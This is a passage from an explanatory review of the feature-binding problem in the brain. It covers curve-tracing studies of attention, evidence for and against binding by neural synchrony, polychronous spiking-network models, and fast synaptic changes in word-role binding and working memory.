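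A raised firing rate could also mean that the stimulus matches the neuron's tuning or has high contrast. Roelfsema answers that attention strongly affects some V1 neurons and hardly affects others. The neurons it hardly affects reliably indicate contrast, and comparing the two groups shows how much of the activity comes from attention. Researchers have extracted both signals at once from recordings in V1, though it is less certain that later areas make the same comparison.

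#### Tracing a curve

The best evidence that grouping spreads comes from curve-tracing experiments. A monkey looks at a small red point while two curves are in view, only one of which touches the point. The monkey then has to look at the circle at the far end of that curve. A V1 neuron responds to a short stretch of line, and nothing in that stretch shows which curve it belongs to, so the brain can find out only by following the curve.

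V1 neurons at first respond equally to both curves, but then their response to the connected curve becomes stronger than their response to the other. In the recordings that Roelfsema describes, this difference appears about 113 milliseconds after the curves do for neurons near the start, and at about 240 milliseconds for neurons near the end. The extra activity persists at the start as it spreads, so the whole curve eventually has an enhanced response. In *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing*, Schmid and Neumann (2025) point out that a spotlight moving along the curve would instead leave the earlier parts behind.

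People take longer to trace longer curves, and they are slower when another curve runs close by. The growth-cone hypothesis explains both findings. Neurons in later areas have large receptive fields, so extra activity can cross a long stretch of curve in one step. But if the receptive field also includes the other curve, that step might spread activity to the wrong line. Neurons with smaller receptive fields in earlier areas then have to spread the activity in shorter steps.

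Danique Jeurissen, Roelfsema and colleagues tested the hypothesis on whole shapes. People looked at line drawings and decided whether two marked points were on the same object. The researchers counted the fewest circles that could fit end to end inside the object from one mark to the other, using larger circles where the object was wider. Reaction times rose with the number of circles, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the observed times, accounting for a little over half of their variation. The model worked less well for recognisable objects, perhaps because neurons tuned to familiar shapes send feedback that links distant parts directly.

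These findings are correlations, but an experiment with mice comes closer to testing cause. Researchers used light to silence V1 at different times after a picture appeared. When they silenced it from the start, the mice were almost blind. When they waited until the first response had passed, the mice could still detect a striped patch on plain grey but could not pick out a textured figure from a textured background. Later activity in V1 is therefore necessary for separating a figure from its background. However, the experiment removed all of that activity, so it can't show that the extra spikes act as a label.

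Curve tracing joins parts of one line in different places, whereas seeing a red square requires joining two kinds of feature in the same place. Roelfsema based his case for the second kind of joining on recordings from several brain areas. Attention raises responses in V4, MT, and the parietal and frontal cortex, and during curve tracing the rise occurs at almost the same time in V1, V4 and the frontal eye fields, an area that helps to control eye movements. The rise can spread from the neurons for square to those for red only if a chain of connections links them through the attended object. Roelfsema acknowledged that researchers don't yet know which patterns of connection do this, so van der Velde and de Kamps's objection to Shruti applies here too. Roelfsema also supported his view with recordings that compare firing rates with synchrony, which the next section covers.

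### Models with feedback

Schmid and Neumann tried to fill this gap for curves with a computer model. It has several layers of units that respond to lines at different scales, and other units that represent the task. Signals travel up through the layers and produce an initial response to every line. The task units then mark the curve at the fixation point, and extra activity spreads from there.

Each unit represents a group of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. These cells have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another that reaches towards the cortical surface. The lower set receives evidence that a line is present. The upper set receives signals from neighbouring units and other layers about whether the line fits with what the curve already includes. Schmid and Neumann suggest that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with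 the whole cortex, lets this second input take effect only where it matters to the task. Without this restriction, extra activity could spread along any continuous line in view.

With one set of parameters, the model reproduced a broad range of the findings, including the delays along the curve and the slowing near distractors. The neurons that detect the lines also group them, so the model needs no separate grouping neurons. The match shows that such a circuit could trace curves, but the role of the thalamus is still a prediction, and the model groups pieces of line rather than colours and shapes.

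Wyatte, Herd and colleagues (2012), in *The role of competitive inhibition and top-down feedback in binding*, simulated how the brain recognizes whole objects. They showed their model a fish. At first, many units in its version of the inferior temporal cortex responded, including some tuned to features that fish don't have. The units for fins and tails received the most input and soon silenced the others through shared inhibitory neurons, leaving a consistent set of fish features active.

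The model made binding errors when the researchers covered half of the fish. The fish units then responded more weakly and inhibited competing units less, so irrelevant features stayed active alongside the relevant ones. Feedback from later layers partly corrected this by strengthening the features that went with the likely category. Rosenblatt's network used the same combination of feedback and inhibition.

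Wyatte and colleagues argued that these ordinary processes are enough for binding in general. But their simulations tested learned binding, because the feedback came from units that had already learned about fish. Such feedback can help with a half-hidden fish. No learned category can supply feedback for an arbitrary pairing, such as a green T, so on-demand binding would have to rely on attention to a place or on the local spread that Roelfsema describes.

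### Several objects at once

All these accounts deal with the objects in a scene one at a time. In Wyatte and colleagues' model, the features of one object outcompete those of the others. In Roelfsema's account, a neuron's response is either enhanced or not, so only one incremental group can exist at a time. He considered using a different firing rate for each object, but thought it hard to see how later neurons could select the information carried by, say, the second-highest rate.

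Some behaviour fits this limit. When Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave participants several curves to trace, the participants traced them one at a time. People also struggle to respond to two visual stimuli in quick succession. Their brains can process both in parallel at first, but they can't choose the second response until they have chosen the first.

A person looking at a busy street doesn't have time to group every object in each glance. The eyes move roughly every 300 milliseconds, and the forward sweep takes up about 100 of those. Tracing a long curve would use most of the remaining 200. At Treisman and Gelade's estimate of about 60 milliseconds per letter, there would be time for three letters.

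People nevertheless seem to see many coloured shapes at once. Base groupings can account for part of this, and memory can account for more if the features of objects a person has already attended to stay joined for a while. Treisman and Gelade would add that vision fills in the rest with pairings that are sometimes wrong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* reports that Treisman said in a lecture that healthy people have the same problem as patients with Bálint's syndrome if displays are brief and attention is overloaded.

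Memory can't be the whole answer, because it raises the binding problem again. To compare a red square with a blue circle, a person has to hold both pairings at once, even if attention made them one after the other. Memory therefore needs some way to keep each object's features separate, such as Hayworth's separate copies or connections that strengthen for a few seconds. Attention solves the problem for the object it selects, but a raised firing rate gives it only one label. Spike timing could in principle supply a different label for each object.

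## Does synchronous firing join features?

Two neurons that fire at the same rate can still fire at different moments, and the brain might use this timing to mark which features belong together. The psychologist Peter Milner suggested in 1974 that neurons responding to the same figure fire together, at different moments from those responding to another figure. Von der Malsburg developed a similar idea into a general theory in 1981, usually called the temporal correlation hypothesis or binding by synchrony. Synchrony means that different neurons spike within a few milliseconds of each other more often than expected by chance.

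In *Synchrony Unbound*, a critique of the hypothesis, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) explain that each neuron would have to send two signals at once. Its firing rate would indicate how well the stimulus suits it, and the timing of its spikes would indicate which other neurons are responding to the same object. *Oscillations, Synchrony, and Neuronal Codes* argues for a second signal on the grounds that two strong responses need not be related. Roelfsema's account, which relies on raised firing rates, faces the same difficulty.

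To see what timing would add, suppose that the four detectors for red, blue, square and circle each fire every 25 milliseconds, and that detectors responding to the same object fire in step. The table gives the times of their first three spikes, in milliseconds.

| Detector | Red square and blue circle | Blue square and red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50 | 0, 25, 50 |
| Blue | 12, 37, 62 | 12, 37, 62 |
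| Square | 0, 25, 50 | 12, 37, 62 |
| Circle | 12, 37, 62 | 0, 25, 50 |

All four detectors fire 40 times a second in both scenes, so a later neuron that only counts spikes can't tell the scenes apart. A neuron that fires only when spikes from the red and square detectors reach it within about 5 milliseconds of each other will respond to the first scene but not to the second. Such a neuron is called a coincidence detector.

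In theory, synchrony does well on the requirements for on-demand binding. Any two neurons could fire in synchrony, including neurons for features that have never occurred together. A neuron could also join one cell assembly (a group of strongly linked neurons that tend to be active together) at one moment and a different one the next. However, timing would limit how many objects the brain could bind at once. If it needs a gap of 5 to 10 milliseconds between groups, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for two to five groups.

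### One bar or two

The hypothesis attracted little experimental work until the late 1980s, when Wolf Singer's laboratory in Frankfurt found that many neurons in the visual cortex of cats fire in clusters that repeat roughly 40 times a second. This rate falls in the gamma band, which covers about 30 to 80 cycles a second (hertz). In 1989 Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Singer reported that neurons far apart in V1 could oscillate in step.

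Researchers recorded from small groups of neurons at two sites about 7 millimetres apart in anaesthetised cats. The receptive fields at the two sites did not overlap, but a single long bar could sweep across both. With one long bar, the two groups oscillated together at about 50 hertz, with no measurable lag. The correlation was weaker when two separate short bars moved in the same direction, and weakest when they moved in opposite directions. Each group had a moving bar in its receptive field in every condition, so the correlation seemed to reflect whether the stimuli at the two sites belonged to one object.

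Shadlen and Movshon thought this result had done more than any other to make the hypothesis popular, but they considered it weak evidence. The paper reported the full comparison for only two pairs of sites. A long bar also excites the neurons between the two sites, and those neurons could pass correlated activity along whether or not the brain is joining anything. When the bars moved in opposite directions, the responses were less rhythmic, which would by itself reduce the correlation. The correlation was also low when contours differed in orientation or direction of motion, yet many real objects have such contours.

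Other findings answered some of the early doubts. The cats in 1989 were anaesthetised, but Gray and Prisco (1997) found similar synchronous oscillations in alert cats and showed that they depended on the stimulus. According to *More Gamma More Predictions*, synchrony also drops from one bar to two in anaesthetised squirrel monkeys, in recordings described in Livingstone's *Oscillatory Firing and Interneuronal Correlations in Squirrel Monkey Striate Cortex* (1996). Andreas Kreiter and Singer saw something similar in area MT of awake macaques, where two groups of neurons with overlapping receptive fields fired more synchronously for one bar than for two bars of different orientation.

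It remained unclear how common the rhythm is. Singer's group, Livingstone and a few others found oscillating responses in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories found them in 2 to 5 per cent. Shadlen and Movshon could not explain the difference, but they argued that either result was a problem for the hypothesis. König and colleagues had found that widely separated neurons rarely fire in synchrony unless they also oscillate. If oscillations are rare, long-range synchrony is too rare to support something as constant as seeing objects. If they are common, the cycle is too short to fit more than a few objects.

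### Forty hertz and awareness

Francis Crick and Christof Koch soon built a proposal about consciousness on these findings. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), they observed that no visual area had neurons corresponding to everything a person sees, although the person has a single coherent picture of the scene. They inferred that the neurons responsible must briefly cooperate across many areas, and that visual awareness corresponds to this shared activity.

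Crick and Koch distinguished joining that is built in during development, joining that comes from long practice (as with the letters of an alphabet), and a fast, temporary kind that works for new combinations. They thought awareness depended mainly on the temporary kind. Psychologists had already linked awareness to attention and short-term memory, and Crick and Koch proposed a mechanism that connected all of these. In their account, attention selects a conspicuous place, perhaps with the help of the thalamus, and feedback then makes the neurons responding to features there oscillate in step, at 40 to 70 hertz. Spikes that arrive together have a larger effect on the neurons receiving them, so the synchronised group can set off working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds. The person becomes aware of whatever reaches working memory.

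Crick and Koch also suggested that people can attend to so little at once because only a few distinct oscillations can coexist. Since this seemed to imply a kind of tunnel vision, they tentatively added a "fleeting awareness" of the rest of the scene, which would last a fraction of a second and contain only combinations of features that development or long practice had already joined. They acknowledged that no experiment supported the step from oscillation to memory.

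They suggested testing such ideas with binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception alternates between them. Pascal Fries, Singer and colleagues did so in 1997 with cats that had a squint. Neurons driven by the presumably dominant eye fired more synchronously, and those driven by the suppressed eye less so. Shadlen and Movshon objected that the researchers had measured neural activity and dominance in separate sessions, with different stimuli. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded from monkeys while the animals reported what they saw, and found that neurons in several visual areas changed their firing rates when the monkeys' perception changed.

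Engel (1998), in *Time, Assemblies, and Consciousness*, continued to link awareness to synchronised groups of neurons. In 2003, however, Crick and Koch wrote that they no longer considered synchronised firing sufficient for consciousness. Their 1990 proposal concerned which contents reach awareness. A later section discusses the separate question of whether the same mechanism would explain why those contents occur together in one experience.

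### Tests with monkeys

In the early experiments, nobody knew how the animals perceived the bars. A fair test has to change whether two features belong to one object without changing the stimuli inside the receptive fields, preferably while the animal reports what it sees.

Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse came close to testing this in 1998. They recorded from separate groups of neurons in V1 while monkeys looked at a textured figure on a textured background, both made of short oriented lines. In some displays, both groups responded to the figure or both to the background. In others, one group responded to the figure and the other to the background. The lines inside the receptive fields stayed the same. The correlation between the groups did not differ between the two kinds of display. Shadlen and Movshon called the result striking but noted two weaknesses. Lamme and Spekreijse had not compared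 trials on which the monkeys judged correctly with trials on which they were wrong, and the peaks in the correlations were so broad that they might not reflect synchrony in the strict sense.

Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) used plaids, two striped patterns that drift over each other in different directions. Small changes in brightness where the stripes cross determine whether people see one patterned surface moving in a single direction or two transparent surfaces sliding across each other. If synchrony joins features, pairs of MT neurons responding to the two sets of stripes should fire more synchronously when the stripes look like one surface. Thiele and Stoner found no such increase in synchrony.

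In 2004 Roelfsema, who had worked with Singer on synchrony in the 1990s, tested whether synchrony joins features, together with Lamme and Spekreijse. They used the curve-tracing task, in which the monkey's eye movement at the end shows whether it has grouped the pieces of line correctly. This let them relate synchrony to behaviour, which the work on cats had not done. Synchrony between V1 neurons was unrelated to whether their pieces of line belonged to the same curve, but firing rates did depend on this. From trial to trial, the rates of two neurons rose and fell together most closely when both were responding to the same curve, mainly because the monkey's attention varied.

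Ben Palanca and Gregory DeAngelis (2005) obtained a more mixed result in MT. Spike synchrony hardly depended on whether two moving features belonged to one object or two. Gamma-band synchrony in the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the many cells around an electrode, could be stronger for a single object, as the hypothesis predicts. But this effect was small compared with the variation between recording sites. It shrank further when the researchers covered part of the display, which removed differences between the two conditions just outside the receptive fields. Some of the effect therefore came from local details of the stimulus.

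Supratim Ray and John Maunsell (2010) found that the frequency of gamma oscillations in V1 of awake macaques rises with the contrast of the stimulus. When they showed a large stimulus whose contrast varied across its surface, neurons as little as 0.4 millimetres apart oscillated at different frequencies. Groups of neurons with different frequencies cannot stay in step. If the bright side of a ball drove one group at 50 hertz and the shaded side drove another at 45 hertz, the two would go from exactly in step to exactly out of step in a tenth of a second. Most real objects vary in contrast, so a label that depended on a common rhythm would fail for them.

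These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that synchrony labels objects in V1 and MT. They are weaker evidence on whether it joins colour and shape, because all of them concerned lines, textures or moving contours in different places, whereas the detectors in the table respond to different kinds of feature at the same place. Shadlen and Movshon regarded joining features at the same place as the easier problem, because neurons in early areas already mark each feature's position. Recordings from pairs of neurons, or pairs of small groups, might also miss a pattern that involves thousands of cells.

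Defenders can also move the hypothesis to later areas. *Cortical dynamics of perception as trains of coherent gamma oscillations* accepts that gamma signals in V1 and V2 follow local contrast, and relies instead on synchronous bursts that one object evokes throughout the higher areas. This version is compatible with Ray and Maunsell's finding, but it no longer applies to V1, where Gray and colleagues had found the effect that made the hypothesis attractive.

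### A signal without a computation

Shadlen and Movshon argued that the synchrony hypothesis describes how the brain signals that features belong together, but does not explain how the brain works out that they do. Even perfect synchrony between the right neurons would leave that unexplained.

They imagined four overlapping arrows. In one place, the edges of two different arrows line up and have the same colour. Neurons in V1 each respond to a small patch of the image, so they would probably join these two edges. Getting the arrows right takes knowledge of which one is on top and perhaps of what arrows look like, and V1 doesn't contain that information. If later areas work out the answer, it is hard to see why they would send it back to V1 to be expressed as synchrony. The connections that run back to V1 also seemed too coarse to select individual neurons.

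A defender of synchrony could reply that explaining the signal is progress, even though a complete theory must also explain the computation. But Roelfsema's account of attention already explains both, whereas synchrony has less to offer on the computation. Neighbouring neurons with similar preferences tend to be connected, which might synchronise their responses to simple contours but would give the wrong answer for the arrows.

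Another objection is that detecting synchrony requires the kind of neuron the hypothesis was meant to make unnecessary. In the example above, the coincidence detector for red and square takes its input from only the red detector and the square detector, so it is a neuron for one combination of features. Van der Velde and de Kamps made the same point about Shruti's timed labels for words.

Synchrony might also be hard to detect among ordinary spikes. Shadlen and Movshon first considered a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random 10 times a second. About 1.4 per cent of the spikes would by chance be followed by three others within 5 milliseconds. A neuron that needed four spikes in that time would therefore fire by chance only about once a second, so its firing would be informative. But a real cortical neuron has roughly a thousand excitatory inputs from its close neighbours alone. If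 each fired 10 times a second, about 50 spikes would arrive in every 5 milliseconds, give or take about seven by chance. A handful of synchronised spikes would be undetectable among these, and only a volley of several dozen would be sure to stand out. Any sudden change in the scene, such as a flash, also makes neurons fire within milliseconds of one another, whichever objects they are responding to.

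*Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (Gansel, 2022) disputes this picture of the cortex. Judging by its energy supply, the human cortex can sustain fewer than one spike per neuron per second. At that rate the thousand neighbours would deliver about five spikes in 5 milliseconds, and a volley of a dozen would stand out. Gansel also objects to an earlier model of Shadlen's, which assumes that a neuron's inputs are uncorrelated and so move its voltage towards the threshold in small steps. Recordings from living animals show quiet periods with brief, large jumps, which suggests that inputs arrive in coordinated volleys. A fast rise in voltage also lowers the threshold for firing, and inhibition that closely follows excitation can leave inputs only a few milliseconds in which to add together.

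This is a good answer to the claim that cortical neurons can't use precise timing. But the average rate understates how active a group of neurons is while it responds to a stimulus, so the true background probably lies between the two figures. Sensitivity to timing also doesn't imply that timing marks objects. Shadlen and Movshon had already addressed sparse firing, arguing that if few neurons are active and each has few effective inputs, there is little need for labels.

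### Narrower roles

In a later defence, Singer still lists the flexible joining of neurons into assemblies as a function of synchrony, but now as one of many. Others include selecting the signals that attention favours, comparing stored expectations with sensory input, and directing signals through densely connected networks. Directing signals in this way does not need a detector for each combination of features. A rhythm makes a group of neurons alternately easier and harder to excite, so input has more effect if it arrives when they are easier to excite. If the receiving group synchronises with the neurons responding to one object, it will mostly respond to that object. This would be a mechanism for attention, so it would also handle objects one after another.

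*More Gamma More Predictions* proposes that neurons synchronise in the gamma band when each one's visual input is predictable from the input of the others. Distant patches of an image are highly predictable from one another when they contain parts of the same long bar or regular grating, and less so when they contain two separate bars. The proposal therefore fits the results of Gray and colleagues in cats without assuming that synchrony labels objects. If it is right, synchrony should be weak within an object whose parts differ.

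Gansel's own hypothesis is that synchrony results from learning recurring events. Neurons that repeatedly receive the same sequence of input tend to strengthen the synapses that are active earliest, so they respond progressively sooner after the sequence begins. If several neurons receive the same input and all learn to respond to its start, they end up firing together. This mechanism could explain learned binding, but not the ability to group features at first sight, which made synchrony appealing.

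### Binding by polychrony

A spike takes from about one millisecond to several tens of milliseconds to travel along an axon, and the delay differs between connections. This is a problem for synchrony because spikes that leave together arrive at different times. Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision*, note that random delays of several milliseconds degrade synchrony in simulations. In 2006 the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich showed that such delays can support a different pattern. In his simulated network, groups of neurons fired in a fixed order at fixed intervals, and the same sequence recurred many times. He called this polychronisation, and each such set of neurons a polychronous group.

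Simon Stringer's group at Oxford proposed that these chains could encode which feature belongs to which larger one. Their example is a scene with a T and an L, each of which has an upright and a horizontal bar. The visual system has to represent which upright is part of which letter. Suppose that one neuron responds to the upright of the T, another to the letter T, and a third, the binding neuron, receives spikes from both. The binding neuron is a coincidence detector. It fires if the three delays satisfy

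*d*(bar → binding) ≈ *d*(bar → T) + *d*(T → binding)

Suppose that a spike takes 3 milliseconds to get from the bar neuron to the T neuron, 5 from the T neuron to the binding neuron, and 8 directly from the bar neuron to the binding neuron. The bar neuron fires at time 0. Its spike helps make the T neuron fire at about 3 milliseconds, and the T neuron's spike reaches the binding neuron at about 8. The direct spike from the bar neuron arrives then too, and the binding neuron fires. If other bars had driven the T neuron, the two spikes would usually arrive at different times and the binding neuron would not fire. Its firing therefore indicates that this bar is part of this T. This can fail, because the T neuron might fire 3 milliseconds after the bar neuron by chance.

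#### The Oxford models

Eguchi, Isbister and colleagues (2018), in *The Emergence of Polychronization and Feature Binding in a Spiking Neural Network*, tested whether such circuits would develop by themselves. They simulated a visual pathway with several layers, whose connections ran up, down and sideways and had random delays. Its synapses followed spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives just after. Each pair of neurons could have several synapses with different delays, so learning could select the delay that worked best.

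The timing of the input spikes was random, and only their rates carried information about the picture. After training, neurons in the upper layers still produced repeating chains specific to particular shapes, and some neurons in the chains had the connections of binding neurons. Eguchi and colleagues suggested that information about features at every scale, including which features belong to which, travels up to the last layer, where the rest of the brain could use it. They called this the holographic principle.

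The test used only three shapes. Isbister and colleagues also questioned the earlier analysis, which had relied heavily on pairs of neurons. Two neurons that both fire fast for the same shape will often produce the same interval between their spikes by chance, so an apparent chain of two may show only that both are active.

In *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (September 2026), Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues therefore looked for complete circuits of three neurons. Their network has four layers that stand for successive areas of the ventral pathway, each with 4,096 excitatory and 1,024 inhibitory neurons. Delays between excitatory neurons range from 1 to 10 milliseconds. They trained the network on simple outlines with three or four sides, where every side either bulged outwards or curved inwards, giving 8 three-sided shapes and 16 four-sided ones.

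Neurons in the network's last layer came to respond to single elements of the outline, such as a bulge on the left, much as many neurons in V4 do. The network did not learn whole shapes because each element appeared equally often in the training set with every form of the other sides, so no combination stood out.

Almost no binding circuits existed before training. Afterwards, Gardner and colleagues counted about 6,300 to 7,300 in each of the upper three layers of the network trained on four-sided shapes. Each layer had fewer excitatory neurons than binding circuits, so the circuits had to share neurons. On average, a binding neuron took part in four or five circuits, and many neurons were the binding neuron in one circuit and responded to a feature in another. The network could therefore represent far more relationships than it had neurons, which eases the problem of needing a separate neuron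 for each combination.

Reusing neurons makes each one less informative on its own. A single neuron's activity can carry at most one bit about whether a given side bulges outwards. The median binding neuron carried about 0.83 bits in the second layer but only 0.36 in the fourth, so a later cell that received input from just one of these neurons would often be unable to determine what had been bound. The information is in the timed firing of all three neurons together. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no neuron that reads this pattern, which leaves open Shadlen and Movshon's question about what would read it.

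The shapes also appeared one at a time, always in the centre of the image. The superposition catastrophe needs two objects, so the simulation did not test whether the circuits prevent it. The researchers measured how reliably each circuit became active when a particular bulge was present and stayed inactive when it was absent. Between 10 and 40 circuits in each test did this very well, which shows that they detect a feature. Showing that they also assign it to the right object would require a scene with two objects, either of which could have the bulge.

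No one has yet found these binding circuits in a living brain. Isbister and colleagues cite recordings from V1 in which spike timing, relative to the rhythm of the surrounding neurons, reliably carried information about the stimulus. These recordings support the assumption that timing matters, but they don't show that any neuron detects whether one feature is part of another. To find such a neuron, experimenters would have to record at least three connected cells at once, know the delays between them, and show that the third responds when the first helps drive the second.

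In any case, the circuits would be learned. The network needed 48 seconds of simulated viewing to form them for the three-sided shapes, more than a hundred times as long as the eyes usually rest on one point. To form them for a combination that has just come into view, synapses would need to change within a fraction of a second.

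## Can rapid changes in synaptic strength join features?

Von der Malsburg's 1981 theory already included synapses that could change this fast, and it gave each synapse two strengths. The permanent strength, *w*, comes from development and learning and changes slowly. The temporary strength, *J*, determines how much effect the synapse has at a given moment, and it can move between 0 and *w* within a fraction of a second. If the two neurons joined by the synapse fire in step, *J* rises towards *w*. If both are active but out of step, *J* falls towards 0, and if they go quiet, *J* drifts back to a resting value. Von der Malsburg later called such connections dynamic links.

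Suppose that permanent synapses connect each of the two colour detectors to each of the two shape detectors. When a red square and a blue circle are in view, the red detector fires in step with the square detector, and the blue detector with the circle detector. The red–square and blue–circle links strengthen while the other two weaken. Stronger links make the linked neurons more likely to fire in step, which strengthens the links further, so a small initial bias can quickly become a clear grouping. If something then excites only the red detector, the square detector becomes active but the circle detector does not. The synapses preserve the pairing for a while after the synchronous firing stops. The network therefore doesn't need a neuron reserved for red squares.

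But something still has to make the right neurons fire in synchrony, and the recordings from V1 and MT give little reason to think that this happens. Links between pairs of detectors also fail in the same way as neurons tuned to pairs of features, because with three objects in view, the links can together represent a combination of features that none of the objects has.

Von der Malsburg was concerned with more than vision. His essay *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) contrasts the unity people find in their consciousness with the huge number of parts in the nervous system, and compares the mind to a force that creates unity in a "sack full of fleas". Dynamic links could join the activity of these parts, but it doesn't follow that this would unify experience.

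### Malsburg synapses and twitching spines

In *Function of the thalamic reticular complex* (1984), Francis Crick combined von der Malsburg's idea with Treisman's theory of attention. He suggested that the reticular complex, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, controls the searchlight of attention. Where the searchlight points, a small group of thalamic neurons would fire in rapid bursts. The bursts would act on rapidly modifiable synapses, which Crick named Malsburg synapses, to create temporary cell assemblies. Some assemblies would be "vertical", joining neurons at different levels of the visual hierarchy, such as a neuron for an edge and one for the shape that contains it.

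If attention has already reduced the activity caused by one of two objects, even the simple rule of linking all active neurons gives mostly correct links. The links could also last briefly after attention moves on, so a person could keep the features of several objects joined at once. In 1990, Crick and Koch instead gave the main role in joining features to synchronous oscillations.

In 1982 Crick had already considered what might change a synapse so quickly. Most excitatory synapses onto the cortex's main neurons are on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions joined to the dendrite by a thin neck. Crick asked whether these spines twitch. They contain actin, one of the proteins that make muscles contract, so an active spine might briefly change shape. If the neck became shorter and wider, it would have less electrical resistance, and more current from the synapse would reach the dendrite.

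Koch and Zador (1993), in *The Function of Dendritic Spines*, argued that spines isolate chemical signals rather than electrical ones, so a change in the spine's neck would have little effect on the strength of the synapse. Suppose an open synapse has a resistance of 5,000 megohms and the neck adds 100. Halving the neck's resistance would reduce the total from 5,100 to 5,050 and increase the current by only about 1 per cent.

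Spines may affect synapses mechanically instead. *Unraveling the mysteries of dendritic spine dynamics* (Kasai, 2023) reviews evidence that they exert force on the axon terminal, the part of the sending neuron that releases the chemical signal. According to Kasai's research summary *Cortical Spine Synaptic Mechanics and Synaptic Chemogenetics*, an enlarging spine pushes on the terminal with a pressure of about half a kilogram per square centimetre, similar to that of a muscle. The push briefly makes the terminal more effective, while the spine's own sensitivity to the signal increases more slowly. This supports Crick's guess that a spine's movement can change a synapse, though the spine acts on the terminal rather than on the resistance of its own neck.

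### Attaching a word to a role

Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020), in *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*, used rapid changes in synaptic strength to bind words to roles, so that a simulated network could distinguish *The truck hit the ball* from *The ball hit the truck*. The network has a "content space" of 1,000 excitatory neurons, in which each word has its own cell assembly, and a separate space of 2,000 excitatory neurons for each role, such as the agent (who or what acted) and the patient (who or what was acted on). Each excitatory neuron has a 10 per cent chance of a synapse onto any other in its own space, and the same chance applies between the content space and each role space. The wiring is random, so no connection is built for a particular word or role.

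Inhibition normally keeps the role spaces silent. *Truck* binds to the agent role when the inhibition of the agent space lifts while the word activates its assembly of 50 to 90 neurons in the content space. Some neurons in the agent space then start to fire, mainly those that happen to have strong synapses from the *truck* assembly. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens the synapses between the two groups in both directions and within the new group. Within a second, the agent space has a stable assembly, which Müller and colleagues call an assembly projection. The synapses from the *truck* assembly to this new assembly averaged 1.25 picoamperes in strength, against 0.54 for synapses from other words' assemblies. Synapses in the opposite direction averaged 0.86 and 0 picoamperes, respectively.

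To answer who hit the ball, the network has to reactivate the latest assembly in the agent space. Each spike makes a neuron there slightly easier to excite, an effect that fades over several seconds. When inhibition lifts again with no word present, the recently active neurons fire most readily, and their strengthened connections reactivate *truck* in the content space. After a five-second delay, a decoder misidentified the recalled word in 0.9 per cent of 250 trials.

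The network can also copy a word from one role to another by recalling it from the first role's space while inhibition lifts in the second's. Every copy passes through the content space, so each role space needs connections only to it. If separate circuits linked each pair of spaces, as in some models that have a separate copy of the neurons for each object, ten spaces would require circuits for 45 pairs.

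Brain imaging provides some evidence for this arrangement. Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene found that they could identify the agent of a sentence from activity in one part of the left temporal lobe, and the patient from another part nearby. Müller and colleagues reduced the activity in their model to a few noisy signals, like those of a brain scan. A decoder could tell without error whether the truck or the ball was the agent when it used signals from the role spaces, but it was wrong 47 per cent of the time, close to guessing, when it used those from the content space. The scans are harder to reconcile with models that use the same neurons for a role whichever word fills it, such as van der Velde and de Kamps's, although the word might still affect how strongly those neurons fire.

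The fast synapses contributed less to these tests than it may seem, because they stored every possible answer in advance and the raised excitability indicated which answer was current. Before each test, Müller and colleagues gave every word a full second to form its assembly in the role space. During the test, a word appeared for only 200 milliseconds, which was enough because its synapses were already strong. A word that had never been an agent would need the full second.

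Müller and colleagues distinguish their task from the usual one of joining features into an object, but one can imagine a version for vision. The network could have one space for each object and open it only while the person attends to that object. Red and square would then be active together, and both would become linked to the same new assembly. However, a link that takes a second to form would be too slow, because the eyes would have moved about three times by then. The model also doesn't explain how the brain chooses which space to open. Shadlen and Movshon's objection to synchrony applies here too, since the model explains how the brain could store a grouping but not how it works out what belongs together.

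### Holding several objects in memory

Memory can allow more time than perception, and it has to keep the features of several objects apart after attention has moved on. A temporary change in a synapse could do this only if it is Hebbian, meaning that it depends on activity in both the sending and the receiving neuron. Many synapses show facilitation, releasing more of their chemical signal for a second or so after a burst of spikes. A 2008 model by Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks showed that facilitation could hold an item in working memory while its neurons were mostly quiet. But facilitation depends only on the sending neuron. If the red detector has synapses onto both the square and circle detectors, a burst strengthens both equally, and nothing records which shape was red.

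In 2019, Sanjay Manohar and colleagues proposed a model of working memory based on rapid Hebbian change. It has neurons for individual features and a pool of conjunction neurons that don't prefer any combination in advance. When a red square appears, the conjunction neurons compete, and the winners quickly strengthen their connections with the neurons for red and for square. If a blue circle appears next, it recruits other conjunction neurons. The neurons representing the attended object stay active, while the other objects are stored only in strengthened synapses. A cue such as "red" can bring back the red square because it activates the conjunction neurons linked to red, which then activate the neurons for square.

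Each conjunction neuron holds all the features of one object, which avoids the false combinations that links between pairs of features can produce. The pool can also be small. In the visual system imagined in the first section, a handful of reusable conjunction neurons, each connected with only the 180 feature detectors, could represent whatever objects appeared. New objects overwrite old ones, however, which fits the fact that people can hold only a few objects in mind. Of the models in this section, Manohar's comes closest to on-demand binding, because its conjunction neurons don't need to have learned anything about an object beforehand.

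Behavioural-time-scale plasticity, discovered in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, acts over a longer period. A single prolonged electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses active up to several seconds before or after it, so one experience may be enough to change them. In 2025 *Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP) endows Hyperdimensional Computing with attractor features* presented this as a mechanism that the brain uses for binding. Hyperdimensional computing represents each object or attribute as a pattern across a very large number of units, few of them active. It usually binds patterns by combining them algebraically, but the original patterns are often difficult to recover from the combination. The proposed rule makes recovery far more reliable by turning patterns into attractors, stable states like those in Hayworth's model that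 a network can reach even from an imperfect starting point.

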